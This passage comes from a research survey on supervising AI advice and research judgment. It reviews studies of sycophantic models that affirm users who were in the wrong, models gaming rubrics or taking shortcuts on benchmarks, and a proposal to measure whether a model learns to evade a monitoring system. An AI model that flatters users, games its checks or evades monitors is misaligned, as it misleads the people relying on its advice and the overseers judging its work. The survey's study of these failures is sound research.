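*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step to limit gaming, so that the model does not train on one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Hiding criteria cannot penalize an error that no criterion covers, so somebody still has to foresee the error. Models may be poor at foreseeing errors. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about mistakes to avoid, the trained model's score did not change.

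### When the crowd sides against the user

Physicians can write criteria for advice on a bleeding joint because medicine has accepted ways to treat one. Quarrels between friends have no such standard, so some researchers use votes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the person's actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

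A model can flatter someone by affirming their actions or self-image without agreeing to any false statement, which Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, the model may tell them they didn't.

The forum's verdicts have limits as a reference judgment. Every post in the set has the same verdict, so a model that always faulted the writer would get a perfect score. A fair test, and certainly a training set, would also need posts where the crowd sided with the writer. The crowd also hears only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the human answers probably reflect American norms. Crowd advice may not be the best available, either. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked models' advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness.

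Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants to find out how flattery affects people. In one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict in their lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model judged themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that one conversation with a sycophantic model reduced willingness to repair the conflict.

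Nobody could establish who had been right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from flattery rather than the absence of criticism. In the other experiment, which used invented conflicts, the comparison answer sided with the crowd against the user.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) therefore compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Among 1,099 people who discussed conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither measure is the same as willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that criticism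 in the earlier study's comparison answers may explain part of the effect found there.

The preference for flattery is better established. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Training on these choices would increase flattery, even though users had not picked the sycophantic model for its usefulness.

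### Advice in ordinary use

Experiments use situations that researchers selected, so they cannot show how often people encounter flattery in practice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations and kept one per user. Automated tools found that in about 38,000 of the remaining conversations, roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Three-quarters of these were about health, careers, relationships or personal finance.

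An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's answer, the rate was 18%, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 51% from Reddit, because Cheng and colleagues selected posts in which a crowd had found fault with the writer, whereas most people who ask Claude for guidance may have done nothing wrong.

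Anthropic used the patterns it found to invent conversations about relationships. During training, Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed the company's written principles. Anthropic then gave newer models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user, which makes flattery harder to avoid. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

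This is a promising sign that training on one kind of advice can help with others. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much the new data contributed. Claude models also graded both the training responses and the test, so the test would have missed any form of flattery that Claude models don't recognize.

Companies can also observe which conversations users like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user ratings of conversations with Claude that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower when users showed signs of having already acted on distorted judgments, and these users often expressed regret. Users choose whether to rate a chat, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, the pattern is what we would expect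 if people give their approval before they learn the consequences.

Transcripts usually end before the consequences of the advice appear. Anthropic could see that 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or a professional, but it couldn't see whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who they would otherwise have asked. The company suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

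### Following people afterwards

A randomized trial can show the effects of advice because chance decides who receives it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute that randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. Participants in eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while the ninth group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

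By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. People were no more cautious when the advice had greater consequences, and more than 60% followed suggestions that an automated grader classed as high-stakes. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

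Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the two groups did not detectably differ. The estimated difference was −0.02 on the study's combined scale, with a likely range from −0.07 to 0.04, so a large benefit or harm relative to the hobby group is unlikely.

The trial also shows that advice can pass an expert check and persuade its recipient without making a measurable difference. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had written rubrics and graded examples to train a safety filter. After reviewing the messages it flagged, the researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's output potentially harmful, and the filter replaced these messages before participants saw them. Experts would therefore have considered most of the advice safe, and three-quarters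 of the participants who received it followed it. On average, they ended up no better off than people who had chatted about gardening or football.

Safety is a low standard for advice, and the result does not show that the advice was useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either kind of conversation compares with having no conversation. A broad well-being questionnaire may also miss a real but narrow benefit, such as a better-written job application.

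People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 on the combined scale. But people who followed suggestions about hobbies also improved more than those who did not, by 0.17. Motivated people may both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons, so comparing followers with non-followers cannot measure the value of the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study of 1,364 Americans. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable actions they had taken or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who used a neutral model, those who used a sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although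 they spent as much time with other people.

Approval and outcome thus moved in opposite directions, though the effect on satisfaction was small and came from a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. They found no difference in emotional well-being. Flattery could also do more harm than usual on these topics, so the effect may be smaller for everyday questions.

Repeated use can itself change how people see an adviser. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One group used a model that remembered earlier conversations, another used a model that knew their answers to a survey, and a third used a model without personal information. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalization did. Without the third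 group, a company might have credited those changes to its memory feature.

Good answers can also fail because of how people use them. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a 2026 experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models did well on their own, but people with access to them were no better than a control group at deciding what kind of care to seek, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. Users left out information and had trouble applying the models' suggestions. A rubric that scores one answer to a fully described case would miss both problems.

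### What outcomes cannot settle

The trials lasted between a few days and three weeks, but it may take years to judge a decision to change careers or end a marriage. One way around the delay is to simulate the future. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes a study in which the school's researchers asked 1,000 adults to write requests for financial advice, then simulated people who asked similar questions from age 22 to 89 and always followed the answers. Following the advice brought the simulated people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a loss of income and how quickly to draw down savings in retirement.

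Stanford's business school reports that many of the simulated people retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000 in savings. This comparison does not measure the benefit of the advice, because the simulated people always followed it, which real people with pressing expenses often cannot do. The simulation is more useful for comparing one model's advice with another's, because the same assumptions apply to both.

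Outcomes are also noisy, since advice is only one of many things that affect a person's life in a given month. Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they needed 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations reliably. The number required grows with the inverse square of the difference:

people needed = 380 × (0.30 / difference)²

Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 3,400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 would take nearly 13,700. Two good training methods might easily differ by even less.

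Even a perfect record of what happened would not show whether the advice was good. A teacher who leaves a secure job to paint may become poorer, more anxious and glad to have done it. The financial simulation avoids this question by using an economic model's definition of a good plan, and the AI Security Institute's trial avoids it by measuring well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding is also open to interpretation, because people who became less satisfied with their friends may have realized that their friends listen badly. Researchers can ask participants what they hope for and measure progress towards it, but people sometimes regret getting what they wanted.

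*RLHS* (2025) argues that, for shopping assistants and similar chatbots, short-term outcomes may nevertheless be a better guide than immediate approval. Suppose an assistant says that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer may rate the conversation highly before the television arrives but would rate it lower afterwards, and training on the early rating rewards the false claim. *RLHS* proposes simulating what happens after the user's decision and collecting the rating then, so that training does not reward such claims.

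This reply is convincing when the result is quick, specific and easy for the user to recognize, but it is weaker for personal problems. People felt slightly worse just after discussing such a problem than after discussing a hobby, so training on mood an hour later might teach a model to change the subject. A difficult conversation with a partner could make both people unhappy for weeks and still be the right step. The simulated version also needs a model that can predict consequences, and a mistaken prediction would reward bad advice just as a mistaken judge would.

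### Choosing an advice task

Advice is the closest to the target of the domains considered so far, and its supervision has the right kind of error, because users approve of flattering answers for reasons that have little to do with their usefulness. Researchers could reuse the test proposed for personalization, training on users' first ratings and holding out their later ones. For interpersonal conflicts, a balanced set of crowd verdicts could be a cheaper reference if the posts being judged are newer than the model's training data.

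Rubrics make differences between methods easy to see. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, the best method scored 12 points above plain ratings, whereas a trial with thousands of people found no detectable effect on well-being. But rubrics are the easiest of these references to game. Researchers should not test only with the rubric they used for training, and at least some of the final judges should assess the whole answer without a rubric.

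General progress in AI models affects the measures of advice quality differently. The best models' HealthBench scores rose quickly, but in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred GPT-4o's advice to the newer GPT-5's on every criterion except sycophancy. Researchers should therefore use more than one measure.

Outcomes are too slow and noisy to supply most training scores, but researchers could use them to check rubric scores and user ratings. They could train several models by different methods, randomly assign people to the models, and test whether the methods with better scores or ratings also led to better outcomes weeks later. Medical researchers look for this kind of evidence before they rely on a surrogate endpoint. The trials so far varied prompts, personal information or a model's manner, so they don't show which training method gives people better advice.

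## Research judgment measured by expert agreement and later results

Research judgment is the ability to choose which questions to study and how to study them, often before anyone knows what will work. Developers who hope to automate AI safety research need models that have it. As with personal advice, experts disagree about which choices are good, and the results arrive late. Some tests score a model by its agreement with experts, while others wait for the results and score the model against them.

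### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The study began with 93 proposals that researchers wrote for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals in answer to similar questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model gets better at evading a monitoring system after reading records of its earlier interactions with that system.

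Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal independently, stated their confidence, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
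|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Discussion raised agreement only when combined with the confidence filter, and the 68% figure is based on just 58 comparisons. Averaging the scores that two discussion partners gave before they talked produced 57% agreement, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random errors. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion could correct. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, which rereading could not settle.

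The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, with 60%, while Opus 5 scored 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 19 scores averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what random guessing would produce. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would average almost 60%.

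Fable 5 may still have some real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on pairs written for different questions when it could see those questions. But it scored 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models on these pairs by 17 points.

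### What the filters remove

The filters kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They did not require everyone to agree, and in 16 of the 85 pairs that Baig and colleagues could check, the majority of the comparison scores contradicted the label. But the filters favoured clear cases, because researchers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

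A research leader probably needs more help with the other four-fifths of cases. A model that could predict whether a technique will generalize when two experts disagree would be very useful, but that ability would add little to its score on a benchmark of clear cases. Filtering also changes whose judgment counts. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score could depend heavily on how well it matches that person's taste.

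Nor can these filters remove an error that the experts share, such as a tendency to overrate elegant experiments.

A model could also score higher than 77%. If errors in the labels and the comparison scores are independent and equally common, a model that always gave the researchers' shared view would score about 87%, by the same reasoning as for users who repeat a choice. That figure is still a limit on agreement and does not measure how often the shared view is right.

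### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, look for expert agreement in a different place. They study questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle in practice, including many in philosophy and some about the risks of AI. People who disagree about whether free will exists may still agree that a particular argument about it is bad. The index combines a test of this kind with two others:

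| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which researchers check for consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

LMCA has a lower ceiling because the human ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore:

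0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Random guessing scores 0. On 10 August 2026 Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with an interval of 2.1 points either way.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from an earlier version of LMCA, in which a text is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection, because the premise only reports what someone believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the poor critique overall scores of 0 to 0.05 and the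 better one 0.95 to 1, whereas Claude Opus 4 gave the poor critique 0.9.

The dataset paper measures such errors with a weighted sum of the differences between the model's ratings and a person's:

error = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevant material + 0.05 × focus on a single issue

Opus 4 differed from the main rater by 0.9 on the overall score, by 0.9 on centrality times strength and by 1 on correctness, so its error was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The current LMCA score is simpler. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts'.

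Emery Cooper, the lead researcher, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the current dataset. Since LMCA makes up 60% of the index, a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches one person's ratings. Comparisons with other raters ease this concern somewhat. On 209 arguments in the earlier version, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had an average error of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, while GPT-5, then the best model, had an error of about 0.208.

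In a separate exercise, four to six people rated about 50 arguments and discussed them for seven to eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters often agreed on the strength of a critique even when they disagreed about its conclusion, which supports the idea behind LMCA. But most of them had helped to create the dataset, so researchers from another philosophical tradition might rate the arguments differently.

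LMCA can also mislead for practical reasons. Long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, and critiques written by models were more often weak, so a model could score well by recognizing the style. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to check trained models, but most of one model's responses hit the length limit before it had finished reasoning. The test had to be repeated on a subset with four times the limit.

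### Checking consistency without an answer key

ACCoRD does not need anyone to judge an argument. Suppose A is the claim that a certain AI system is conscious, and B is the claim that its developers will deny it. Nobody may know whether A is true, but every situation in which both claims hold is also a situation in which A holds. A model's probabilities should therefore satisfy:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

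If a model gives A a probability of 30% and, in a separate conversation, gives "A and B" 40%, it has made a mistake whatever the truth about consciousness. Researchers can detect the mistake without knowing which number is wrong.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. A model that answers 90% and 80% is consistent, and so is one that answers 10% and 5%, although they disagree about whether the system is conscious. A model can also pass by answering 50% every time. Other rules would catch this, since three mutually exclusive possibilities cannot each have a 50% chance, but a coherent set of false beliefs would satisfy every rule. Training for consistency alone could therefore make a model's mistakes more consistent without correcting them.

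Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency tests of 18 types for ACCoRD. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

DTBench, the remaining part of the index, does have an answer key. Its 407 questions are about decisions in which, for example, someone has accurately predicted what the model will do, or the model interacts with a copy of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked the answers. Fable 5 gets 98% right, which leaves little room to compare the best models.

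### Why Opus 5 leads the index but not TASTE

Opus 5 has the highest index score but is near chance on TASTE, where Fable 5 comes first. The two benchmarks may measure different abilities. A critique in LMCA usually presents its whole argument, whereas the quality of a research proposal depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the experiment will work and whether someone has already done it.

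Some evidence from TASTE supports this explanation. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but their importance ratings correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23. Yet the models' own preferences closely followed their importance ratings. The models seem to combine a proposal's qualities differently from the researchers, and a model with this problem might still get good marks for its individual arguments.

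But Opus 5's low score, and so the apparent conflict between the benchmarks, could come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. In the main test, Baig and colleagues asked each model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When they instead asked for the model's own judgment, with the same scoring guide, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, a difference of only about ten pairs, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, also reached 62%.

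Filtering may also have lowered every model's score on TASTE. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped select the best ones at several stages, which may have removed many of the weaknesses that a similar model would detect. The later filters kept pairs in which a researcher still saw a large difference. The remaining pairs may therefore have contained unusually many differences that people notice and models miss. Such a benchmark could be good at finding gaps in models' judgment while underestimating how well they would judge ordinary proposals.

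Noise is the simplest explanation for the difference in ranking, although the two abilities may well differ too. To find out, researchers could have the same experts judge both arguments and proposals, and use many more pairs. About 370 independent pairs would halve the interval on TASTE to 5 points either way.

### Forecasts that events settle

A forecasting contest avoids shared expert error because forecasts are scored against what actually happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters at the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest lead is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

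Forecasting scores have no absolute scale, so any comparison with people has to be fair. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if every question is as easy as whether the sun will rise. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that leading models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it employs such forecasters, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season.

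Event outcomes are also noisy. Suppose each of many events has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The better forecaster's penalty is on average only 0.01 lower per question, but chance typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. It would take roughly 320 independent questions for the average advantage to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Comparing two training methods that produce more similar forecasters would take even more.

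Forecasting contests mostly use questions that can be settled clearly and soon, which leaves out much of what a developer cares about. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far this success extends. Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, depend on what would happen in each case. Decisions about careers and experiments do too. Events can't settle the whole comparison, because only one of the possibilities happens.

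### Predicting what researchers find

Questions about the results of completed studies come closer to testing research judgment, provided the results are newer than the model's training data. A researcher could ask a model which of two methods scored higher in a recent experiment and check its answer against the result, even if most experts had expected the opposite. This tests whether the model can predict results, but not whether it can identify which results matter. Published studies are also a biased sample, since they include only ideas that someone thought worth trying and often exclude failures.

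Research judgment can also be measured against what other researchers did afterwards. *TastyBench* measured how quickly papers gained citations and found that frontier models were bad at predicting this. The researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research. A paper may attract them because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The test covered four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals. Together, the proposals addressed the communities' tasks and used their methods, but rarely included the specific approaches and plans that people pursued.

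A model could lose points on this test for having a better idea than anyone in the field. *IdeaTaste* checked this possibility with a blinded expert review. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so they were more likely to be weak ideas than good ones the field had missed. But reviewers from the same field may also undervalue directions the field neglects.

### Training on investors' judgments

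These benchmarks test models' judgment but do not show how to train it. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on labels from professional investors. They work at the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater and used Tinker, a fine-tuning service from their collaborator Thinking Machines, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

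The six tasks involve sorting information. In three of them, a model decides whether a document is relevant, for instance whether a central bank's statement signals the direction of interest rates. The others mostly involve finding where standard text begins in a document or an email. An answer is correct if it matches the investors' label.

With a simple description of each task, five frontier models averaged about 48% accuracy. After experts wrote better instructions and reframed some tasks, the average rose to 77%. One change let models label an article "relevant but uninteresting", such as news of a small company's stock market listing. Much of the original gap therefore came from task descriptions that left out what these investors wanted, and the investors could explain much of it.

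Automatic attempts to improve the instructions brought no further gain, and no frontier model reached the 80% that the investors expected of a system they could trust. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the investors' labels and report that it was more accurate than every frontier model they tested, at a fraction of the cost. Fine-tuning also worked best in Ye and Benton's research-plan setting, though they used another model in place of the expert.

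The financial study is stronger evidence in one respect, because its labels came from people doing their own jobs. But it covers only data that Bridgewater had cleared for release, and its tasks range from matters of taste to finding the end of an email. It measures agreement with one firm's investors and does not test whether the selected documents led to better investments.

### Using these tests to compare training methods

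Forecasts and new research results offer the most secure reference judgments, because the answers do not exist yet and so cannot leak. Expert labels are available sooner, but they are scarce. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE mainly as a final test of methods trained on other data, which is sensible because TASTE has only 92 pairs.

TASTE also contains flawed supervision. Researchers could train a model on the scores people gave before discussion and test it against the scores they were confident in afterwards. However, the first scores agreed so rarely that their errors may be mostly random, and studying hard-to-supervise tasks requires errors that people share. Completed research is better suited to this. Researchers could train a model on experts' predictions, withhold the experimental results, and then use those results to check whether the model had learned to correct the experts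 or only to imitate them.

The index is precise enough to detect moderate differences between models, and Opus 5 was still about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. TASTE is too small to detect such differences, and forecasting needs hundreds of questions to do so. A model can take shortcuts in all of them, such as recognizing a writing style in LMCA or copying a prediction market's price in a forecasting contest. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' ratings, some models looked for the techniques each researcher liked instead of assessing the proposals.

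General progress has raised scores on the index roughly steadily since late 2024 and has nearly closed the gap in forecasting. TASTE scores show no clear rise with newer models, but noise in the test could easily obscure one. None of the benchmark studies compared training methods, so they don't show whether a method that improves judgment on one test would also improve it on another.

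## Whether results carry over from one test domain to another

Some developers expect uncheckable tasks to become less of a problem as they train models on more kinds of checkable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, much of it fan fiction as he recalled, and its improvements did not carry over well to other writing. GPT-2 began to generalize after learning from a broad sample of the internet. Amodei expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said that developers "already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".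 He had a little doubt about tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, where models might improve without becoming fully capable.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that models already write well, but they think this is because people can give reliable feedback on writing and developers have trained models on similar tasks, using human feedback or a model's critiques of its own work. If they are right, good writing is no evidence that models will also become good at tasks where human feedback is systematically wrong.

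Researchers can't settle the dispute by studying a commercial assistant's writing, because the assistant was trained on both checkable tasks and human preferences. They have to train one model on each and compare the two models.

### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran this comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model without assistant training. Every run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts. The runs differed in the source of the prompts and in the reward, which was either a check against a known answer or a reward model's score.

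| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

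The chat columns show how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score 45% as much as chat training did and the Arena-Hard score 71% as much, so Amodei is right that some improvement carries over.

Adding more subjects helped only a little. Another team trained a model on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on mathematics. This is evidence that breadth alone won't close the gap, but most of those questions were about science and technology, a much narrower range than Amodei has in mind.

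Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger. The chat-trained model never saw a reference answer, yet it improved at mathematics almost as much as the model trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize correct reasoning. Much of the improvement appeared after only 1,000 chat prompts, so training may mostly have drawn out skills the model already had. A skill the model lacks might not transfer as easily.

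The advantage of chat training does not depend on one judge or on longer answers. Every model scored lower with a second judge and on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting, but the chat-trained models stayed well ahead in both cases. Both chat tests still measure only a model judge's preferences.

Creative writing shows a similar gap. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*) trained models to reason before answering everyday requests and used a reward model to score the answers. Their models' average scores across three chat tests and one creative writing test were 10 to 25 points higher than those of models trained for mathematics. This comparison is less controlled because other developers built the mathematics models with different data and methods.

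The training method also affects how much carries over. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version used reinforcement learning from correct answers, and the other imitated a larger model's solutions. Their average mathematics scores were close, at 53.8% and 49.8%. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation, the original model averaged 45.7%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 21.1%.

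Reinforcement learning in one domain does not always preserve skills in others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same mathematics training shifted the performance of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. Whether transfer helps or harms can therefore depend on the starting model.

On chat and writing, this evidence favours Bowkis and colleagues, because direct feedback achieved much more than mathematics did. The larger question remains open because none of these experiments measured performance on a task where people's judgment is systematically wrong, and all of them used models far smaller than the ones Amodei was describing.

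### Whether the better method stays better

Even if skill does not transfer, a stand-in task could still identify the best training method. Yin and colleagues trained eight versions of the same model, which allows a rough check. Of the 28 possible pairs of versions, 26 had different scores on MATH500. In 13 of those 26 pairs, the version with the higher MATH500 score also did better on AlpacaEval, which is no more often than expected by chance.

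The mathematics test failed because the methods hardly differed on it. All eight scores fell between 77.6% and 81.0%, and with 500 problems, chance typically moves a score by almost 2 points. On AlpacaEval, the same methods differed by up to 31 points. A researcher who chose a reward by its mathematics score would have had no sign that the choice mattered so much for conversation.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained models with and without reasoning in six set-ups, and the ranking of the two methods carried over better between more similar tasks. Reasoning gave a higher average chat score in all six set-ups and a higher creative writing score in five. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge exam with an answer key, it raised the score in only two. Chat scores would therefore have been a good guide to which method was better for writing, but a poor guide for the exam. However, model judges scored both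 the chat and the writing, so some of the agreement may come from preferences that the judges share.

### When a benchmark predicts the result of training

Researchers often test a reward model on a benchmark before using it to train another model, because that training is expensive. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether this keeps researchers from choosing a bad reward model. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

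One study first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers written by another model. A reward model's benchmark score correlated with the quality of its choices at 0.87. The study then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where benchmark scores predicted results much less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results, and some of the highest-scoring ones did worse, typically because they had been built from a different model than the one being trained. The benchmark was therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models, but not for identifying the best of the decent ones.

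Choosing the best of several finished answers requires only that a reward model rank them correctly, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. If the order is correct, it will pick the best answer, but such small differences may provide only a weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect rankings is always optimal for choosing among finished answers, yet can be less effective for training than a less accurate one.

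The same caution applies to the weak-to-strong experiments, which measured only how accurately a model judges existing material.

The evidence for personalization is weaker. *Personalized RewardBench* compared the ranking of reward models on its benchmark with the ranking of the models trained against them. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternative benchmarks. These correlations are based on only six reward models, so even 0.37 could easily be due to chance. No such comparison exists yet for research judgment, and *TASTE* and the Conceptual Reasoning Index already give conflicting assessments of Opus 5.

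### Fixes for ten alignment failures

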